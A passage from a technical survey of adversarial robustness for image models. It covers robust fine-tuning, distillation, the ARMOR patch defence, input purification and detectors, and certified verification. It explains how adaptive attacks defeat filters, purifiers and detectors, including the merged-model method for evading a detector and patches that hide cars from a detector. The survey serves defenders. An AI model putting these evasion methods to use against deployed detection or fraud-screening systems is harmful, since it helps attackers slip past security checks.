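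Another approach leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and puts a trained filter in front of it. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, as the filter. Training teaches the autoencoder to give clean and attacked versions of the same image similar compressed forms. This training needs no labels and no access to the backbone, so the method would suit a defender with many unlabelled images.

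The reported results are inconsistent. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the system had 66.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 40.3% under 20-step PGD, which should be the weaker attack. On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with 18.3% under AutoAttack and 56.6% under PGD. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 40.3% on CIFAR-10 and 18.3% on CIFAR-100, and an attack designed for the filter might lower it further. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell from 91.6% to 79.3%. So far, the more dependable way to get robustness without changing the backbone is to start with a robust one and train only the last layer.

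### When a robust teacher makes the student worse

A defender who needs a small model, or who finds a robust model for the same classes, may consider adversarial distillation. This is adversarial training in which a student model learns to match a robust teacher model's probabilities instead of the labels. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) reports that, across many public teachers, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students, contrary to what one would expect.

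Researchers have traced the problem to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of the same type on CIFAR-10 using six methods, then collected the training images that every network misclassified under attack. ResNet-18 had 5,217 such images out of 50,000, and a much larger network had 1,559, so the difficulty depends partly on the student's size.

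The teacher's confidence on these images matters because it affects the gradient of the loss. In a two-class problem, let p be the teacher's probability for the right class and q the student's. The gradient with respect to the student's score is q − p. If the student cannot tell the classes apart, q is 0.5. If p is also 0.5, the gradient is zero and the image does not change the student. If p is 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, almost as strong as the −0.5 from a hard label. The student can then match the teacher's probability only by memorising accidental details of the image, which an attacker can exploit on new images.

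Lee and Chung proved this for a simplified two-layer network that has no access to one of the useful features. With the unsure teacher, its robust error on new inputs approaches zero. With the confident one, it stays at about one half or more. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern, averaged over five distillation methods:

| Teacher on the unlearnable images | Student's clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Fall from peak robust accuracy |
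| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident (entropy 0.06) | 84.3% | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| Unsure (entropy 1.88) | 85.1% | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

Entropy measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability across the classes, and its maximum for ten classes is 2.30. The confident teacher was a network trained on 100 million generated images, and its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 66.1%. Early stopping would have reduced the difference between the students, since part of it comes from robust overfitting.

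Choosing a teacher this way takes only one extra training run. The defender adversarially trains a model of the student's type, collects the training images that the model's best checkpoint misclassifies under attack, and picks the candidate teacher whose predictions have the highest average entropy on those images.

These experiments used CIFAR, which has tens of thousands of images. A factory is unlikely to find a robust teacher for its own defects, but it could use its own model as the teacher. In Lee and Chung's tests, using the best checkpoint from an earlier adversarial training run as the teacher reduced the student's overfitting, while using the last checkpoint made it worse. Whether this helps with 1,500 images is unknown.

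### ARMOR, a defence built for hundreds of images

Most of the datasets above have thousands of training images. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 780 to train a detector to find cars in video from a fixed camera above a side street, and another 63 to test it. The detector, YOLOv3, has more than 60 million parameters and had already learned to find cars in other aerial images.

The attacker in this study tries to keep a car from being detected by sticking a printed patch on its roof. The same patch has to work in every image, at different angles and in different light. The attacker cannot change any other part of the image.

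Robust fine-tuning was unstable on this dataset and gave poor results, so ARMOR uses no computed attacks in training. It relies on the bounding boxes, the rectangles that annotators draw around each car and that any detector needs anyway. Training has three phases:

1. Fine-tune the detector on the original images in the usual way.
2. Black out everything outside the boxes, place a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car, and continue training.
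3. Add the original backgrounds back for some of the images and train again.

The second phase makes the detector rely on the car instead of its surroundings, and on more of the car than its roof. But it also trains the detector to classify anything that isn't black as a car, which the third phase corrects.

The table gives the detector's average confidence on real cars. Detectors normally report an object when confidence exceeds 0.50.

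| Detector | No patch | Patch made on the pretrained detector | Patch made on the detector under test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained only | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The last column shows results under an adaptive attack, in which the attacker has the defended model's weights and knows the method. Wang and colleagues then tried five variations of this attack. The strongest, which started from a random patch, reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. ARMOR therefore makes the attack much harder but does not stop an attacker with full access. No other defence in the study scored above 0.30 under the standard adaptive attack, even though several were tested with a patch made only for the underlying fine-tuned detector.

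Removing the parts one at a time shows that the black backgrounds matter most. Random patches alone raised confidence under the adaptive attack from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the second phase raised it to 0.59. The third phase eliminated the false detections.

ARMOR also worked on a dataset of 541 images from drone footage of a car park, where its confidence under the adaptive attack was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ordinary fine-tuning. When real cars carried printed patches designed to attack the pretrained detector, confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR and 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning. ARMOR was weaker on motion blur, with a confidence of only 0.65 on blurred toy cars without a patch, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning.

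The 63 test images came from the end of the same video as the training images, so they are a weak test of how well the detector would work at another site. Average confidence can also hide cars the detector missed completely. The method protects against patches on objects, but the result doesn't show whether it protects against small changes to every pixel. This is still the most relevant result for a defender with hundreds of images, because it shows that a narrow threat model can make up for a lack of data.

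### Attacks prepared on a public backbone

Every downloaded backbone carries the risk that an attack made on it will also work on a model fine-tuned from it. In the ARMOR experiments, an attacker without access to the fine-tuned detector made a patch using the pretrained one, and the patch lowered the fine-tuned detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36. Patches of random pixels left confidence at roughly 0.78 or higher, so the mere presence of a patch does not explain the drop. Fine-tuning had adapted the detector to street scenes but kept most of its weaknesses. Attacks on commercial vision-language models also succeeded without access to their weights.

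The experiment probably overstates the danger a little, because the attacker also had the defender's training images. It covers one type of detector and one type of attack, so the size of the effect for others is uncertain. A patch made on YOLOv3 did much less damage to YOLOv11n, a small model of a different design. It lowered that model's confidence after ordinary fine-tuning from 0.66 to 0.55.

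The risk should be greatest when the defender trains only the last layer. A ResNet-50 with a new last layer for ten classes has about 23.5 million weights, of which about 20,000 are new. An attacker with the public backbone has all the others, and can compute a perturbation that changes the backbone's features without knowing the last layer. Training only the last layer is therefore dangerous with a standard backbone, but reasonable with a robust one, which limits how far the features move.

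Keeping the backbone's name secret gives little protection, because an attacker can prepare attacks on several popular backbones. Changing the model's weaknesses is more useful. Against ARMOR, an attacker who started from the patch made on the pretrained detector did worse than one who started from random pixels, which suggests that training had removed much of the weakness the two models shared. A defender can measure how much weakness is still shared by adding a last layer trained on their own images to the public backbone, attacking that model, and then running the altered images through the deployed model.

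### Choosing by dataset size and backbone

The following procedure is for image classifiers facing small pixel changes. For a detector facing printed patches, ARMOR's training is a better first attempt.

1. Look for robust backbones whose pretraining budget is at least as large as the one in the threat model. Public robust versions exist for ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50.
2. Screen the candidates by training only the last layer on attacked images. Include a few standard backbones, but judge those by clean accuracy after ordinary training of the last layer, since their robust accuracy will be near zero at this stage.
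3. Fine-tune the best two or three according to the table.
4. Choose between them by robust accuracy on validation images, then run AutoAttack and the attack from the public backbone on the test set.

| Labelled training images | With a robust backbone | With only standard backbones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 1,000 | Train the last layer on attacked images. Train the rest only if validation results clearly improve. | Train all weights with a gradually increasing budget. Expect little robustness, and put more effort into limiting access. |
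| 1,000 to 5,000 | Train the last layer on attacked images, then all weights at a fifth to a tenth of the usual learning rate. | Try TRADES at a fixed budget and plain adversarial training with an increasing one. |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | Do the same, and compare the result with a strong standard or CLIP backbone trained with an increasing budget. | Do the same, and include a CLIP backbone. |

The boundaries between the rows are rough. The first row is an extrapolation, because the smallest classification dataset in these studies had 1,020 training images. Nearly all the datasets also contain ordinary photographs, which resemble ImageNet. Medical scans and close-ups of machine parts don't resemble it, so training only the last layer may give poor clean accuracy on them. The defender then has to train all the weights, even with only a few hundred images, and should watch the validation curve closely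 for robust overfitting.

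## Cleaning inputs before the model sees them

Most of the defences described so far change the classifier, and a defender with a few hundred images may have too little data to do that well. Input preprocessing instead uses a filter g to alter each input x before it reaches the unchanged classifier f, so the system outputs f(g(x)). A simple filter needs no training, and a more complex one can be trained on unlabelled images or obtained pretrained.

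The cleaning step g and the model f together form a model, f(g(x)), and an attacker who knows g can search for inputs that fool it. Most of the methods below looked strong until someone attacked them this way.

### Fewer colours, smoothing and compression

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images hold more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the excess. They tested simple filters that remove some of it. One reduces colour depth. For a colour value v between 0 and 1 and a depth of b bits, it computes

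g(v) = round((2^b − 1) · v) / (2^b − 1).

One way to clean an image is to round each pixel value to four bits. This leaves 16 levels, which lie 17 steps apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a change of two or three steps usually disappears. Another way is to apply a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. This removes isolated odd pixels and keeps edges fairly sharp.

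Xu and colleagues ran eleven attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with an attacker who did not know the images would be filtered. Reducing the images to four-bit colour raised average accuracy on the attacked images from 2.3% to 44.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 93.1%. A median filter of 2 by 2 pixels raised accuracy on the attacked images to 77.3% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 89.3%.

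They also warned against relying on a single filter. If the filter rounds every pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white), an attacker can set each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain grey to a person, but the filter turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed that ordinary-looking images work too. Their attack adjusts an image step by step as usual, but after each step it applies the filter and checks whether the classifier gets the filtered version wrong. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on every image against both three-bit colour and the median filter. Three-bit colour raised the average ℓ2 length of the changes needed from 0.214 to 0.945, which is still only about 4/255 per colour value if spread evenly. The median filter did not increase the size of the changes needed.

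JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones imprecisely. This may remove faint perturbations. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG alongside other filters in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. One filter discards half the pixels at random and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits the rest. Another, called quilting, rebuilds the image from 5-by-5-pixel patches chosen from a million patches of clean photographs, so none of the attacker's pixels remain.

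The best of these filters kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet, but the attacker in those tests did not take the filter into account. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy with the strongest filter to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered. In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues measured only 0.24% accuracy for a ResNet-50 behind a JPEG filter alone, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

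### Random resizing

If an attacker can plan around a fixed filter, the defender can make the filter unpredictable. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels per side, then placed it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of every image. The method needs no training and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 2.7 percentage points.

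When the attacker ignored the resizing, an ImageNet classifier kept 97% to 98% accuracy under two multi-step attacks, measured only on images it had originally classified correctly. Xie and colleagues also tried attacks that accounted for a small set of versions, and the strongest of these lowered accuracy to 32.8%. They considered an attack on all 12,528 versions computationally impossible.

It turned out to be unnecessary. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% with perturbations of at most 8/255 by averaging the gradient over random versions of the input, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

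Preprocessing can also weaken a model that was robust without it. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues measured 30%, well below what the same kind of adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the model learned to resist only weak attacks.

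### Detectors that reject suspicious inputs

A detector only has to flag a suspect input and either refuse it or pass it to a person. Because it doesn't have to recover the right answer, many researchers in 2017 hoped detection would be easier than classifying such inputs correctly.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, then one designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. In the table, "larger changes" means that the average ℓ2 change was larger than the one needed when there is no detector.

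| Detector | Attacker ignores it | Attacker targets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra class for attacked images (MNIST) | Catches 98.5% | Every attack succeeds, with 10% larger changes |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Catches 81%, and flags 28% of clean images | Attacks evade it, with 34% larger changes |
| Disagreement when units switch off at random (CIFAR-10) | Catches 95% | 98% of attacks succeed, with changes five times as large |
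| Blur over 3 by 3 pixels (MNIST) | Undoes 80% of weak attacks | Attacks succeed with no larger changes |

The second detector had caught 99% of simpler attacks, so its first reported success came partly from an easy test. The blur fails because it averages neighbouring pixels, which is what one layer of an image network does. The blurred system is therefore a network with one more layer, and the attacker can follow its gradient as before.

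To attack a classifier and a separate detector at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one model with an additional class, "detected". If the classifier's highest score is M and the detector's output is D, which is positive for suspicious inputs, the extra class gets the score

(D + 1) · M.

With M = 10 and D = 0.2, "detected" scores 12, so the merged model outputs "detected". If the attacker lowers D to −0.3, "detected" scores only 7, and the merged model outputs the classifier's answer instead. An ordinary attack that pushes the merged model towards any real but wrong class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

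This did not work against the detector that switches off units at random, which still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner then succeeded by attacking many random versions of the network together. They considered this detector the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, although the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked unchanged.

Some detectors had learned a quirk of the dataset. One worked on MNIST because the border pixels of clean images are almost always pure black and the attacks had changed them slightly. It found no difference between clean and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, where borders vary. A defender whose images all come from one fixed camera could easily make the same mistake, because a detector may learn patterns specific to that camera and an attacker can avoid changing the pixels where they appear.

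Xu and colleagues used their filters to build a detector. It compares the classifier's output on the original image with its output on the filtered versions, and flags the image if they differ too much. It caught 85% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms. In tests by He and colleagues, it was not much harder to fool than colour reduction alone. Sharma and Chen got past it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 just by using stronger settings of the standard attacks (*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, 2018).

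Combining detectors did not help much either. Warren He and colleagues combined three detectors that other researchers had designed independently, and the attacker needed hardly more distortion to evade all three than to evade the strongest one alone.

### Purification with a generative model

A purifier uses a generative model trained on normal images to replace the input with a similar but more typical one. Early versions failed in the same way as the filters. PixelDefend, which searches within the budget for the most probable image, reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9% and found no benefit from putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

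They also found a problem that even a perfect purifier would have. On MNIST, they used a generative model to produce images that looked like the original digit but still fooled the classifier. A perfect purifier based on that model would return such an image unchanged, because the image is already typical of the model's output. In practice, Defense-GAN, the purifier they were attacking, was imperfect, and their attack on the whole system succeeded only 45% of the time.

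Diffusion models revived the idea. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, works like this:

1. Take the input, which may or may not carry a perturbation.
2. Add random noise in, say, 100 small steps. (Generating an image from nothing typically starts from 1,000 steps' worth.)
3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step. It cannot tell the attacker's changes from the added noise, so ideally it removes both.
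4. Classify the result.

After t steps, the noisy image is

xₜ = √āₜ · x + √(1 − āₜ) · noise,

where āₜ starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. The table gives the result for a commonly used noise schedule and an attack of 8/255.

| Noising steps | Standard deviation of the noise, on the scale of 0 to 255 | Noise relative to the attacker's largest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 22 | 2.8 times |
| 100 | 41 | 5.4 times |
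| 200 | 74 | 11 times |

An adversarial perturbation can affect a classifier's score more than noise five times as large, because random changes mostly cancel. In the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the noise after 100 steps typically shifts the score by 0.09, while the attack still shifts it by 0.91. The denoiser therefore has to remove the perturbation, and it is more likely to succeed if the noise has hidden so much of the input that it must rely mainly on what it has learned about images in general.

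That is also why the amount of noise is a compromise. Too little leaves traces of the perturbation, while too much means the model has to generate missing detail, which may change the object in the picture. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that adding more noise steadily raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

### How DiffPure's score fell

Nie and colleagues reported 71.29% robust accuracy for their input-cleaning defence on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, which would have been competitive with the best adversarial training of the time. Later studies tested the same defence at the same budget and found lower robust accuracy. Lee and Kim measured 51.13% in 2023 using a better attack, and Li and colleagues then reduced it to 45.83%, with clean accuracy at about 90%.

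The score fell slowly mainly because the attack takes so much memory and computation. An attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, which takes more memory than most graphics cards have, and the noise is different each time. Earlier attacks approximated the gradient, but Li and colleagues computed it in full by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. They averaged it over 20 random draws at each of 200 attack steps, which required 4,000 runs of the purifier per image, or 400,000 denoising steps. Doubling the number of draws or attack steps made no real difference, so this attack had probably reached its limit.

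DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, went further by searching for the random paths through the purifier on which it is most likely to work. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare several purifiers on CIFAR-10. "All ten" counts an image as correct only if the system classifies it correctly on ten consecutive submissions by the attacker.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | PGD, attacker unaware of the purifier | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, all ten |
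| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.8% | 0.04% | – | – |
| DiffPure | 90.0% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 17.7% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 89.1% | 32.4% | 13.2% |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD attacks | 96.0% | 92.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| FlowPure, with random noise | 89.6% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 21.9% |

ADBM, a purifier from Li and colleagues, is a diffusion model fine-tuned to remove adversarial perturbations as well as noise. It was 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure on average in their tests, but eight points less robust than DiffPure under the DiffHammer attack.

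The FlowPure model trained on PGD attacks learns to map attacked images directly to clean ones, without adding noise or lowering accuracy on clean images. It is the best of the group against attackers who don't know about it but almost useless against those who do, which makes it the clearest example in the table of why defenses need testing against informed attackers.

The last column matters wherever an attacker can try again. A random purifier gives a different result each time, so a fraudster can keep submitting one promising image until it gets through. The randomness also affects honest users. DiffPure classifies about 90% of clean images correctly on average, but only 74% correctly on all ten of ten attempts.

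All of these results are far below the 70% or more that adversarial training with generated images achieves on CIFAR-10. They are also below the 58% it achieves without extra images, even though the purifiers' diffusion models had plenty of training data. Collaert and colleagues concluded that purification gives no meaningful protection against an attacker with full access.

### Compression that invents detail

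Räber and colleagues found that purifiers built from compression models do seem harder to attack when their output is realistic. Modern compression models are neural networks that shrink an image to a short code and reconstruct it. Some minimize the difference from the original, which tends to make the result smooth. Others favor realism and fill in plausible textures, such as leaves on a tree, where the code has lost the real ones. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255 under the most effective adaptive attack tried on each purifier.

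| Compression model | Less realistic version | More realistic version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperprior, and HiFiC as its realistic counterpart | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| MRIC | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 8.60% | 21.18% |

Realism helped in every pair. Räber and colleagues concluded that the realistic versions did not simply hide their gradients. One of their checks was to train a second network to imitate the compression and use its gradients instead.

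These results are too weak to build a defence on yet. Even the best result leaves four images in five misclassified, and true accuracy is probably lower because the tests were limited. Most of the attacks ran for only ten steps, when a thorough test on CIFAR-10 can need hundreds, and MRIC was tested only against standard PGD.

Keeping the choice of purifier secret doesn't help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on one fast diffusion purifier and tried them unchanged on others based on filters, compression and diffusion. With perturbations of only 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Switching randomly between purifiers would therefore add little protection. The attacker had access to the classifier in these tests, so the attacks may succeed less often when its weights are private.

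### Delay, lost accuracy and erased details

A filter takes almost no time, but a diffusion purifier may run a large network 100 times for each input. Li and colleagues reduced this to a single step with a sampler that adds no new noise while denoising. Clean accuracy rose from 90.5% with the original 100 steps to 91.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 45.8% to 41.4%.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, blur the image slightly and restore it with a diffusion model made for sharpening pictures. They report that this is 44 times as fast on average as other diffusion purifiers. They also found that merely converting attacked ImageNet pictures to whole-number colour values brought accuracy back to 38%, because the attack had relied on fractions that an image file cannot store. Defenders should round attacked images before testing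 a purifier, or they will credit it with accuracy that rounding alone restores.

Reduced accuracy on clean inputs is a bigger worry. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure lowered the clean accuracy of Collaert and colleagues' classifier by about six points. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are harder to tell apart, clean accuracy fell from 80.7% to 61.7%. A purifier is likely to do more damage when a task depends on finer distinctions.

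Reading medical scans and inspection images often depends on very fine details. A hairline crack in a metal part, for example, might be one pixel wide, 40 pixels long and 10 grey levels darker than its surroundings. A 3-by-3-pixel median filter deletes it because the crack never fills more than three of the nine pixels in a window. After DiffPure's 100 noising steps, the crack is about 9.5 levels darker than the metal, but the noise averaged over all 40 pixels is still 6.5 levels, so even an ideal observer who knew exactly where to look would often miss it.

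The denoiser then fills in the lost detail with whatever was common in its training data. If it was trained on everyday photographs, those data included no cracks of this kind and no small fractures in X-rays, so it may replace the evidence with smooth metal or healthy bone. It could also add texture that looks like disease. The studies of DiffPure and of compression used CIFAR and ImageNet, so how often this would happen on X-rays is unknown, but there is strong reason to expect the problem to be worse than on photographs.

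Training a purifier on the defender's own images is at best a partial solution. A hospital with a large unlabelled archive could do it, although the archive would contain few examples of rare diseases, but a factory with 500 images could not. It is more practical to fine-tune the classifier on purified clean images so that it adapts to how purification changes them. Guo and colleagues found their filters more effective when the network was trained on filtered images. However, fine-tuning can't recover details that purification has removed, such as a crack.

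Before deploying any purifier, the defender should run all the clean validation images through it and compare each class's accuracy before and after, since overall accuracy may barely change even if accuracy on a rare class drops. Someone who knows the subject should also compare a few dozen of the original images with their purified versions, especially images from the rare classes.

### When preprocessing is still worth having

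Preprocessing is worth using mainly because some attackers cannot or do not adapt to it. In Collaert and colleagues' test, a purifier raised accuracy from practically zero to 89% against an attacker who had the classifier's weights but did not know about the purifier. Many real attackers know less. Preprocessing may well stop someone who prepares images on a public backbone and gets only a few attempts, like the dishonest policyholder in the insurance example.

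It is hard to say how long that will last. Wang and colleagues' attack only requires guessing that some purifier is present, and published code makes it easy to act on that guess. The 89% is therefore a fair estimate for today's careless attackers, but the adaptive result is the better basis for planning if a single successful attack would do serious damage.

Xu and colleagues point out that a detector can also reveal an attack before it succeeds. An attacker who searches for a working image by trial and error makes many failed attempts first, and the detector may catch some of them. This helps only if someone acts on the alarms, most of which will be false if attacks are rare.

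Preprocessing should be one layer among several, placed in front of a model that is already as robust as the data allow, and the defender should attack the combined system as a whole. Xie and colleagues' random resizing moved an adversarially trained model from 56th to second place among 107 entries in a 2017 contest, but thermometer encoding made a similar model less robust under a proper adaptive attack. The defender should remove the preprocessing if it lowers accuracy on clean inputs and the combined system is no more robust than the model alone.

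## Proving that small changes cannot alter the answer

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, while a proof gives a lower limit that no future attack can change. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best known attack.

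Most such proofs use one of two methods. Bound propagation calculates how far a change to the input can move the network's scores. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and bases its guarantee on the vote counts.

### Pushing an interval through a layer

An example layer has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. One neuron adds the inputs, and the other subtracts x₂ from x₁. Each then applies a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

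Interval bound propagation gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out, the centre of each interval is the neuron's ordinary output, and the half-width is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Here both half-widths are 0.2:

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0.
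- h₂ = x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

Both intervals are exact, and the ReLUs do not change them. Suppose the next layer computes the score h₁ − h₂, and the model accepts a part if the score is above 0.1. The lowest score the intervals allow is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the highest is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The proof fails because the lowest score is below 0.1.

But h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so no attack within the budget works. Because intervals omit the fact that both neurons depend on the same input, the calculation paired the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7.

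The final interval is twice as wide as the true range. If every layer outputs the sum and the difference of two values, and the ReLUs pass every value through unchanged, the interval is four times too wide after four layers and 32 times too wide after ten.

### Tighter bounds and splitting into cases

A tighter method describes each neuron by a formula in the inputs instead of by two numbers. In the example, the x₁ terms cancel and the bound is exact. The difficulty is a ReLU whose input z may be negative or positive, because no single straight line describes it. The verifier therefore encloses it between two lines. If z lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero), then

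αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The choice of α matters. Suppose the score is 0.1 + ReLU(z) − 0.5z, with z between −0.2 and 0.6, and the verifier has to prove that it stays above zero.

| Method | Lowest possible score | Proof? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | −0.2 | No |
| Lower line with α = 0 | −0.2 | No |
| Lower line with α = 1 | 0 | No |
| Lower line with α = 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
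| Separate cases for z below and above zero | 0.1 | Yes |

The last row is an example of branch and bound. Within each case the ReLU is a straight line, so the bound has no slack there, but 20 uncertain ReLUs can produce more than a million cases. The verifier drops a case once the bound proves that case safe, and stops altogether if it finds an input that breaks the model.

α,β-CROWN combines these steps. It came first in the yearly contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. It adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, splits ReLUs into cases when the bound is still too loose, and does most of the work on a graphics card.

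When a verifier runs out of time on an image, the image counts as uncertified even though the model may be robust on it. Ladner and colleagues report two CIFAR-10 networks, each checked at a perturbation size of 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network has 66.04% certified accuracy and 6.58% of images unresolved, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The wider network has 60.28% certified accuracy and 14.33% unresolved, which puts its true robust accuracy between 60.3% and 74.6%, so it may be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

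### Training a network that a verifier can handle

A verifier can prove little about a network that was not trained for verification. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 2/255. It kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The result was the same for their networks trained on other datasets and at other perturbation sizes. Ten images are a small sample, but certified accuracy on these networks is evidently close to zero.

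Certified training computes the loss from the bounds. Suppose intervals show that an attacked picture of a cat can score anywhere from 2 to 5 for "cat" and from 1 to 4 for "dog". Training then uses the worst case, 2 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", which gives a loss of 2.13. The midpoints of the intervals would give only 0.31. Lowering the worst-case loss requires weights that keep the intervals narrow.

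Training that starts with wide intervals is unstable, so developers usually start with clean images and gradually increase the allowed perturbation, much as they do when fine-tuning a standard backbone for robustness.

Surprisingly, loose intervals work better in training than tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations: tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise, and training on intervals produces networks for which the intervals become tight.

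Intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so recent methods mix the two. MTL-IBP minimises

α · (loss from intervals) + (1 − α) · (loss from PGD),

where α is now a weight between 0 and 1. SABR pushes a smaller interval through the network, placed around an attacked image. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD term with distillation from an adversarially trained teacher. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they tried α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Clean accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy rose too at first, then dropped sharply, because the network had become too hard to verify.

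The table gives results on CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, combines intervals with linear bounds.

| Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP, as trained for the 2026 competition | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
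| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 8/255, the best of these networks misclassifies 45% of unaltered images. Adversarial training on the same 50,000 images reaches 86% clean accuracy and 58% robust accuracy, but the robust accuracy is not proven.

SortNet is built so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the right class leads by more than twice the budget, no attack within the budget can change the answer. Certificates therefore take almost no extra computation, but the method requires a special type of network. At a budget of 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.94%, well below that of the other recent methods.

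Six years of new methods have added little at a perturbation radius of 8/255, though they have made real progress at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 training runs to find good settings. At 8/255, plain interval training, the oldest method, reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 54.18% and 35.27%.

They also found that researchers commonly choose these settings on the test set, and they did the same in their main comparison. When they chose the settings on separate validation images instead, every method did worse at 2/255. The proofs for the individual test images still hold, but the published percentages overstate how well the methods would do on new images. Part of the drop may come from training on less data, since they set aside a fifth of the training set for validation.

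### How large a network can be

Ladner and colleagues' competition shows what verifiers can now handle. Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The table lists results for α,β-CROWN, where "solved" means it proved the property or found a counterexample.

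| Task | Parameters | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision warnings for aircraft, five inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classification, about 4,000 inputs | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 at 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
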